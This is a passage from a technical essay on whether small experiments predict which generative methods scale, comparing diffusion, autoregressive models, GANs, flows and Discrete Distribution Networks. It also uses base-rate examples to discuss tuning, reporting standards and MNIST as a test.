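| Blocks of 8 tokens, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 |

The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 comes entirely from a change in scoring. The usual bound averages over random orders of filling in the tokens, but a diffusion model in use normally fills in the token it is most confident about next. Wang and colleagues computed the likelihood for that order. So more than a quarter of the apparent gap came from scoring diffusion on orders it doesn't normally use.

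The other reductions come from changes to the model itself. A block model generates blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. With blocks of one token, it would generate text in the same order as an autoregressive model. Part of the improvement at small block sizes therefore comes from making the diffusion model more autoregressive, and smaller blocks reduce the number of tokens it can generate in parallel.

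Wang and colleagues also changed how they measured the gap between the fitted curves. The earlier method started with the autoregressive loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and extended the diffusion curve until it reached the same loss. For the whole-text model, that point is at about 10²¹ FLOPs, ten times the compute of the largest run. Instead, they started with the diffusion loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and found how much compute the autoregressive model needed to match it. That amount, about 8×10¹⁸ FLOPs, is between their smallest and largest budgets. For the same models, the earlier method gives a gap of 10.5 and the new one gives 12.8.

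A test at 3×10²⁰ FLOPs showed why they were right to avoid extrapolation. All three models trained at this budget had losses about 1.1% higher than the fitted curves predicted. The curves are so flat that 1.1% of the loss corresponds to roughly 20% of the compute. They predicted the difference between the models more accurately. For blocks of 16 tokens, they predicted a difference of 0.257 nats from the autoregressive model and measured 0.262. An error that affects both methods equally cancels out in a comparison, so the order of two methods can be easier to predict than the score of either.

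Neither set of results suggests that diffusion will soon overtake autoregressive models on likelihood. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the whole-text diffusion model has a slightly steeper slope than the autoregressive model, with an exponent of 0.0659 compared with 0.0618. But the fitted curves would cross only beyond 10³⁶ FLOPs, which is too large to have practical meaning. The order can change much sooner when data is limited. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which masked diffusion overtook autoregressive models after many passes through the same text.

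Likelihood also did not predict which model would do best at mathematics. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The diffusion model from the family with the 23-fold gap solved 65.8% of the test problems, compared with 62.9% for the autoregressive model and 58.8% for masked diffusion. The autoregressive model did best on six other benchmarks, which score answers by likelihood.

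### Tuning and hyperparameter transfer

Every comparison so far depends on settings such as the learning rate, and poor settings can create or hide a crossover. Xiao warns that good ideas may fail because nobody tuned them enough, while mediocre ones may succeed against a badly tuned baseline, as Lucic and colleagues had found among GANs. When researchers fit a scaling law to results from several scales, poor settings can also distort the fit, as Yin and colleagues found for video.

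In one of Xiao's experiments, models of increasing width all used the same learning rate, and training became unstable at about 10²⁰ FLOPs. Adding a normalisation step to the attention layers stopped the instability and lowered the loss. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to width also stopped the instability, and it gave a better loss in the wide models, with or without the normalisation. The two learning-rate rules had given almost indistinguishable results in models up to 1,024 channels wide.

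Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others developed maximal update parametrization, or μP, so that the best settings for a small network also work for a much wider one. It adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that each training step has about the same effect at any width. A team can then try dozens of settings on a small model and use the best ones on the large model without further tuning. Hyun and colleagues' learning-rate rule for GANs is based on the same reasoning as μP.

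von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, applied a version called CompleteP, which also covers changes in depth. They objected that the study behind the 16-fold gap had used one learning rate and one batch size throughout. They tuned their basic settings on models with 25 and 50 million parameters and carried them over to models with up to 10 billion. The learning rate still had to change with the batch size, and the best batch size grew with the amount of data. By their fitted formulas, ten times as much data calls for batches about 6.6 times as large and a learning rate about 1.9 times as high.

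With these settings, their forecasts held for runs with up to 50 times the compute of those in the fit. They also found that diffusion that replaces tokens with random ones was catching up with masked diffusion. Its loss was 3.2% higher at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but only 1.7% higher at 10²¹ FLOPs. Even here, it is hard to say when a crossover would come. Extrapolating from the 3.2% gap with the published exponents gives a crossover at about 2×10²³ FLOPs. Drawing a line through the two measured gaps gives about 3×10²⁴ FLOPs, some 16 times as much compute.

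μP has limits too. In another of Xiao's experiments, a μP setup did better than a simpler rule at small scale and then lost to it. The setup kept weight decay constant, as μP's developers had recommended, but μP assumes that training length stays the same, while Xiao trained larger models for longer. More generally, μP helps a team give each method a fair chance at every size. It can't say which method will win, and it covers only some of the choices involved. Wang and colleagues did not use it, and they kept the learning rate and batch size of the study they were revising so that their results would be comparable. Von Rütte and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the new estimates as well.

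### When small experiments are reliable

Small runs work well for questions whose answers don't depend on scale. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the benefits of most Transformer improvements didn't depend on scale. Changes to a language model's training data also tend to have similar effects on small and large models, until the small models are over 1,000 times smaller. A developer can therefore compare datasets on small models before training a large one.

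Small-scale results are harder to extrapolate for methods than for datasets, because changing the method can change the slope of the scaling curve, as it did with the LSTM and the Transformer. There is less reason to expect a different slope when only the data changes. The evidence on data supports using small models to choose a dataset for an image generator, but it provides much weaker support for using them to choose between diffusion and a normalizing flow.

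Forecasts for a single method can also hold at much larger compute. Yan and colleagues' forecast for pixel models held at five times the compute, and von Rütte and colleagues' at 50 times. Xiao points to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes accurate predictions from runs with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, though OpenAI did not explain exactly how it made them. Xiao's own forecasts failed at less than 10 and 30 times. The difference may be due to how well each team tuned its settings and how carefully it fitted its curves. The successful forecasts show that reliable extrapolation is possible with a mature recipe, which new methods seldom have.

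### What a small-scale paper should report

No small experiment can settle which method will win with a thousand times more compute, but a paper can give its readers enough to make a reasonable estimate. At a minimum, it should include:

- **Results at three or more scales.** They should cover at least a hundredfold range of compute, for both the new method and its strongest rival. With 1% errors at the two ends of that range, the exponent gap would be uncertain by about 0.004. If the new method's lead shrinks as compute grows, the paper should say so.
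- **The compute of every run and how the team counted it.** The common shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out part of the attention layers' work. In Wang and colleagues' smallest models, that part came to 29% of the training compute for diffusion and 17% for the autoregressive model, so the shortcut would have favoured diffusion.
- **The number of distinct training images and of passes through them.** Readers need both to judge whether a method won because it overfits less.
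- **The tuning of each method at each scale.** This means the number of settings the team tried, or the rule it used to carry settings from small models to large ones.
- **The spread across random seeds.** If repeating the largest runs would cost too much, repeating the smallest still shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
- **The fitted curve, its uncertainty and a test of it.** The paper should state what loss floor the team assumed, and compare the forecast with at least one larger run that the team left out of the fit.

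## What separated the successes, and what a list of successes can prove

Few papers that introduce a new method report results at several scales, so readers often judge the method by what happened to earlier ones. Diffusion scored poorly on toy datasets and now dominates image generation. Whether we should expect the same of any new method with an original idea and modest results depends on what the methods that scaled had in common, and on how many others shared those traits but failed to scale.

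### Six families side by side

In this table, large-scale use means a training run on roughly 100 million images or more. For one-step generators, it means distilling a text-to-image model already trained on that many images.

| Family | First small datasets | Years to large-scale use | What had to change | Keeps improving? | Equal to rivals at equal compute? | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
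| PixelCNN (2016) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Transformers; codes or patches instead of pixels | Yes, by a power law | No for image features, untested for generation | Almost none pixel by pixel |
| VQ-VAE (2017) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet 128×128 | 4 | Sharper compressor, Transformers | Yes | Mixed results against diffusion | Compression common, discrete codes less so |
| Diffusion (2015) | Spiral, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 6 | Network, noise weighting, guidance | Yes, by a power law | Ahead of GANs in 2021 | Dominant |
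| GANs (2014) | MNIST, faces, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Networks, losses, penalties | Yes, after redesign | Behind in 2021, untested on billions of images | Mostly inside tokenizers |
| Normalizing flows (2014) | MNIST, faces, CIFAR-10 | 11 | Patch-by-patch Transformers, added noise, latent space | Yes, in the few runs so far | Close to older diffusion models | Rare |
| One-step generators (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 2 or fewer | Continuous time, average velocity | Yes | Close to many-step diffusion on FID | Some distilled text-to-image models |

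The waiting times partly reflect when each family appeared. In 2014, few researchers could have found 100 million images to train on, whereas one-step generators could start from existing large diffusion models. Flows took the longest, eleven years, but hardly anyone tried to scale them for most of that time.

Every family of methods also changed a great deal as it was scaled up. Nobody has scaled the original versions of NICE's coupling layers or the 2015 diffusion objective to web-sized data. So a precedent supports, at most, the claim that some later version of a new method might scale, after changes its inventor can't yet name.

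All six families kept improving once researchers had adapted them, so continued improvement can't explain why only diffusion became the standard method.

### Looking for counterexamples

Several other properties might explain it. One way to test them is to look for a family that had the property but is not standard today, or one that led the field without it:

| Property | Had it, but is not standard today | Lacked it, but led the field |
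|---|---|---|
| Stable training | Pixel models | GANs until 2021 |
| Parallel computation in training | Pixel models, Glow | None |
| Cheap sampling | GANs, Glow | Diffusion |
| Training that favours visible structure | GANs | None |
| Use of Transformers and latent spaces | STARFlow, GAT | Diffusion in 2021 |
| Sustained investment | GANs | None |

Stability helped diffusion compete with GANs, but pixel models were also stable and did not catch on. Instability in small runs may also disappear in large ones, as BigGAN's did on a larger dataset. In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, Gwern argues that if GANs are unstable on a million images but stable on a hundred million, they are unlikely to become unstable again on a billion. The argument is reasonable, but GigaGAN still needed a replacement for the usual form of attention to stop training from collapsing on web images.

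Ease of tuning fits the cases better than stability does. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a Transformer. The older design, post-norm, was more sensitive to its settings at every size they tried. They point out that an architecture that is better in theory is worse in practice if nobody can find good settings for it. This may have happened to GANs. GAT needed a new learning rate for each model size, while DiT reportedly trains with the same settings at every size.

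All six families do most of their training in parallel, so comparing them can't show how much parallel training matters. The closest thing to a test is PixelRNN, which trained partly in sequence and took more than twice as long as Gated PixelCNN to reach about the same score. Later large pixel models used Transformers, which don't need to train in sequence.

Fast sampling was clearly not decisive. GANs and Glow needed one pass to generate an image, while the diffusion model of 2020 needed a thousand. *DiP* (2026) describes diffusion as having decisively surpassed GANs despite its "immense computational demands". How the number of steps grows with image size may matter more. A pixel model's steps increase with the image's area, while a diffusion model can use the same number of passes at any size, though each pass takes more computation on a larger image. This distinguishes diffusion from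 pixel models but not from GANs, which also use a fixed number of passes.

The case for an objective that favours visible structure is stronger. None of the six families has produced good large images while giving equal weight to every bit of detail. Diffusion, VQ-VAE and GANs all avoid equal weighting, and even STARFlow trains by maximum likelihood only on compressed images with added noise. Pixel models do weight every bit equally, and they need far more compute. However, this explanation could be made to fit almost any method after the fact, and GANs show that favouring visible structure does not guarantee success at scale.

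By 2026, researchers had combined all six families with Transformers and most of them with latent spaces, so compatibility with these two components no longer separates the families. Diffusion also overtook GANs on ImageNet without either one, since Dhariwal and Nichol used a U-Net on pixels. Image generators still don't need a latent space. *DiP* reaches an FID of 1.79 on ImageNet at 256×256 without one, and *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) describes text-to-image training directly on pixels at up to 1024×1024.

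The families have also become harder to tell apart. *Cubic Discrete Diffusion* turns an image encoder's features into discrete tokens, much like VQ-VAE, and then generates them by filling in many hidden values at once, like masked diffusion. It reports strong scaling from 900 million to 3.7 billion parameters. Counting this as a success for VQ-VAE or for diffusion would be arbitrary.

Investment is the hardest factor to judge, because success attracts it. The diffusion results of 2020 and 2021 drew in many researchers, whose work improved the results further. A bad result can discourage investment. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) reports that in May 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto found their continuous diffusion model for text to be 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive model. The field then cared mostly about getting the lowest loss for a given amount of compute,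 so a method that far behind was "difficult to take seriously". The measurement applied to only one model, but it may have driven away people who could have narrowed the gap.

There are six families and at least as many explanations, so nobody can work out how much each factor contributed. The cases show that a method can become a leading one even if sampling takes a lot of compute, and that no property in the table is enough for success by itself. They are also consistent with the idea that success requires parallel training and an emphasis on visible structure, but six examples can't establish that.

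*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay that describes itself as partly "vibes", suggests that no single property is enough because scaling requires a suitable objective, suitable data, an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, a good optimiser and adequate infrastructure, all at once. If a new method had an independent 70% chance of meeting each requirement (an invented figure), its chance of meeting all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

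Small tests can miss some of these problems. The essay gives the example of a bug that leaks a little information about future tokens into an autoregressive model's input. A small model may lack the capacity to use the leak, while a large one learns to rely on it and then fails when generating text on its own.

### Discrete Distribution Networks, a current example

Lei Yang (2025), in *Discrete Distribution Networks*, introduced a method that belongs to none of the six families. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. The network, DDN for short, has L layers, and each layer outputs K candidate images at once. During training, the program compares the candidates with a training image x and keeps the closest:

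k* = argmin_k ‖f_l(x*_{l−1})[k] − x‖²,

where f_l is layer l, x*_{l−1} is the image chosen in the layer before it, and [k] picks out candidate number k. The chosen image goes into the next layer, which outputs K refined versions of it. Training reduces the squared error of the chosen candidates only. To generate a new image, the program picks one candidate at random in each layer.

In the main experiments, K was 512 and L was 128. Each choice among 512 candidates takes 9 bits to specify, so a path of 128 choices through the network takes 1,152 bits, and there are about 10³⁴⁷ possible paths.

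Choosing only the closest candidate causes two problems. An output that is never the closest gets no training, much like a dead code in VQ-VAE, but generation can still pick it at random. The outputs can also end up in the wrong proportions. Suppose 80% of the data lies near −1 and 20% near +1, and ten outputs start evenly spread between them. Five outputs settle at each value, so half of the generated samples will be near +1 instead of 20%.

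Yang's remedy, Split-and-Prune, counts how often each output is the closest. If any output's count is more than twice an equal share, or less than half of one, the program duplicates the output with the highest count and deletes the one with the lowest. In the example, this moves outputs from +1 towards −1.

DDN is unusual in that another program can choose among the candidates at each layer, because each candidate is a complete image. Yang trained a DDN on faces without captions, then used CLIP to pick the candidates that best matched a phrase such as "wearing sunglasses". This needs no gradients or retraining, but CLIP has to score all 512 candidates in each of the 128 layers, a total of 65,536 evaluations for a single image.

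The experiments were small. Yang used a server with eight consumer graphics cards to train models with 407,000 parameters for MNIST, 74 million for CIFAR-10 and 93 million for faces at 64×64. These are the CIFAR-10 scores in the paper's comparison:

| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early GAN | 37.1 |
| An energy-based model | 38.0 |
| Glow | 46.0 |
| DDN | 52.0 |
| Gated PixelCNN | 65.9 |
| VAE | 106.7 |
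| VQ-VAE | 117.4 |

The comparison leaves out diffusion, which had reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 five years earlier. It also puts VQ-VAE last, yet VQ-VAE's descendants include DALL-E and Parti, so a poor FID on CIFAR-10 evidently doesn't rule out success at scale.

Even within the paper, one toy result was a poor guide to performance on faces. On two-dimensional patterns such as spirals, Split-and-Prune reduced the mismatch with the true distribution from between 15 and 31 to less than 0.15. On faces, leaving it out raised the FID only from 43.1 to 55.3, while leaving out another technique, Chain Dropout, raised it to 182.3. Chain Dropout replaces the closest candidate with a random one 5% of the time, so that a small dataset doesn't train the same few paths repeatedly. Yang suspects that it also rescues dead outputs. Since its main purpose is to limit overfitting, it might matter much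 less with a billion images.

Yang lists several obstacles to scaling. Split-and-Prune deletes parameters that have already had a lot of training, and squared error makes the images blurry. DDN also has too few paths for complex images, even though the number is astronomically large. DALL-E's 1,024 codes carry 13 bits each, or 13,312 bits in all. DDN, at 9 bits per layer, would need about 1,480 layers to match that. Yang proposes choosing a candidate separately for each image patch, so that each layer involves many choices instead of one.

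*discrete generation*, a post by someone else, suggests changing the method to choose each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(−β · error), with β rising during training. Near misses then get some training early on, and the choice increasingly favors the candidates with the lowest error. The post describes the results only as decent.

Yang discussed the paper on the forum Hacker News, under the name diyer22, in *I invented a new generative model and got accepted to ICLR*. One reader asked whether DDN scales. Yang replied that the project had taken less than three months, with one person doing almost all the work, and that the results were "far from SoTA" (state of the art). Another reader asked how the paper had been accepted with so few comparisons. Yang credited its novelty and quoted a reviewer who wrote that the 2015 diffusion paper "was almost not noticed for 5 years" and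 asked whether today's image generators would exist without it.

### Six out of six, or 3%

The comparison supports the reviewer's argument for publication fairly well, because other people can't improve an idea they have never heard of. The reviewer also thought that nobody else was likely to come up with DDN. The history of diffusion gives some reason to doubt this, because Song and Ermon later reached much the same method by another route.

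As a forecast for DDN, the comparison is worth very little. Suppose that 200 generative methods work on toy data and that 6 of them eventually scale. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.) All 6 successes began small, so a history of successful methods shows a perfect record:

P(worked on toy data | scaled) = 6/6 = 100%.

Someone with a new method needs the reverse:

P(will scale | works on toy data) = 6/200 = 3%.

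A poor early score like diffusion's doesn't improve the odds either. If half of the 6 successes and half of the 194 other methods had poor early scores, then 3 of the 100 methods with poor scores succeeded, the same 3% rate as for all 200. A poor early score would be a good sign only if it were more common among the methods that scaled than among those that didn't.

Useful evidence has to separate the methods that scale from those that don't. Suppose 5 of the 6 successes gained on their strongest rival over a hundredfold range of compute, and only 20 of the other 194 methods did. A method that passes this test would probably still fail, but its chance of success would be 5 in 25, or 20%, up from 6 in 200, or 3%, before the test.

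The rate also depends on what counts as one method. Counting the GAN family as a single success leaves out its many losses and network designs that failed. DDN is one specific design, so it is fairer to compare it with NICE or iCT than with all normalizing flows or all one-step generators. Few specific designs have scaled without major changes.

### Neglect is not failure

The 3% assumes that the other 194 methods would have failed at scale, although many methods have never been tried at that scale. Suppose researchers tried only 50 of the 200 at scale and 6 worked, a success rate of 12%. The other 150 might all fail or all work, so the true share of methods that can scale could be anywhere from 3% to 78%. The untested methods would probably do worse than 12%, because researchers tend to test the most promising ones, but this is a guess.

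Neglected methods sometimes turn out well, as autoregressive flows did once TarFlow combined them with Transformers. The Idempotent Generative Network of Assaf Shocher and colleagues is still an open case. They train a network so that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, which should turn any input into a realistic image and leave realistic images unchanged. According to Yang, they didn't test it on CIFAR-10 and hadn't released their code, so DDN's comparison with it covers only faces, where DDN had an FID of 35.4 and the Idempotent Generative Network had 39. The comparison doesn't show how either would do with a thousand times more compute.

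Neglect of a method is still some evidence against it, though weak. Some researchers may have tried it, got poor results and not published them, and experts who passed it over may have had good reasons. But a method that nobody has tested at scale should be counted separately from one that has failed at scale, and a history of successful systems leaves out both.

### Does a good idea have to work on MNIST?

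Toy datasets can also serve as a filter, a more modest use than forecasting. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) quotes a saying among researchers, "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all", and adds that a method that does work on MNIST may still fail elsewhere.

Alex Cloud, an AI safety researcher, defends the first half of the saying in *Omniscaling to MNIST*. Cloud argues that a good idea should work at every scale, so anyone with a clever idea should test it on MNIST before going further. Such tests take very little compute. Cloud's sample code trains 256 small classifiers, each for ten passes through the data, in 15 seconds on one A100 processor. MNIST experiments also helped to establish VAEs, GANs, dropout and the Adam optimiser, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. But this is another list of successes, and it leaves out the ideas that looked good on MNIST and later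 failed.

Cloud offers a better argument from a project on language models. The team had found that a model could pick up another model's preferences from unremarkable number sequences the other model had generated. They then produced a similar effect with small MNIST classifiers, which suggested that the effect was not a quirk of language models. MNIST was useful here because it differed so much from the original setting.

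Cloud also says the rule is false, because effective methods exploit the structure of their data, and language has structure that handwritten digits lack. Some properties also appear only in large systems. Success on MNIST isn't enough either, so Cloud asks anyone who presents MNIST results as evidence to explain how the method would apply to real systems and why it should work there. Some ideas in image generation also don't suit MNIST. VQGAN, for example, compresses images so strongly that almost nothing of a digit would remain.

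A commenter on the post objects that MNIST is a bad filter for ideas because its digits are so easy that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can handle them. According to the commenter, many good ideas start to work only on harder problems, so people who test them on MNIST would wrongly reject them. Many other ideas work only on MNIST and similarly easy datasets such as CIFAR-10. The commenter would use MNIST mainly to check that the code for a diffusion model isn't badly broken, and prefers slightly harder datasets for anything else.

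There is some direct evidence that MNIST is too easy a test for generative models. *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (2018) recounts that Fashion-MNIST came about after its creator got bored trying out generative networks on MNIST, because all the generated images looked equally good however complex the model was.

Lourie and colleagues provide evidence that small tests can also lead researchers to reject good methods. They trained language models of several sizes with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73% chance of finding a good configuration for the larger model but only a 28% chance for the smaller one, which needs 16 tries to reach 73%. So a new method that does badly in a small test may just need more tuning,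 especially if its rivals come with settings refined over years.

With enough tuning, small experiments can answer hard questions. Lourie and colleagues trained more than 1,500 models with 4 to 134 million parameters and settled on pre-norm, the newer position for the normalisation layers, over post-norm. The search took about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model, whereas the field had originally needed almost three years to reach the same answer. Their forecast for much larger models was less certain. They predicted that post-norm would eventually do better if the two designs could have different loss floors, but not if they shared one.

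MNIST can be both an unreliable filter and a useful one. Suppose that 8 of 1,000 new ideas could scale, and that a test on MNIST passes 6 of those 8 and 194 of the rest (again, the numbers are invented). An idea's chance of scaling is 0.8% before the test and 3% after passing it, the same 3% as in the earlier example. The test takes only a few minutes of computing and makes the chance almost four times as high, but it also rejects two ideas that could scale. Nobody knows how many good ideas are lost this way in practice, because researchers seldom try a method at scale after it has failed on digits.
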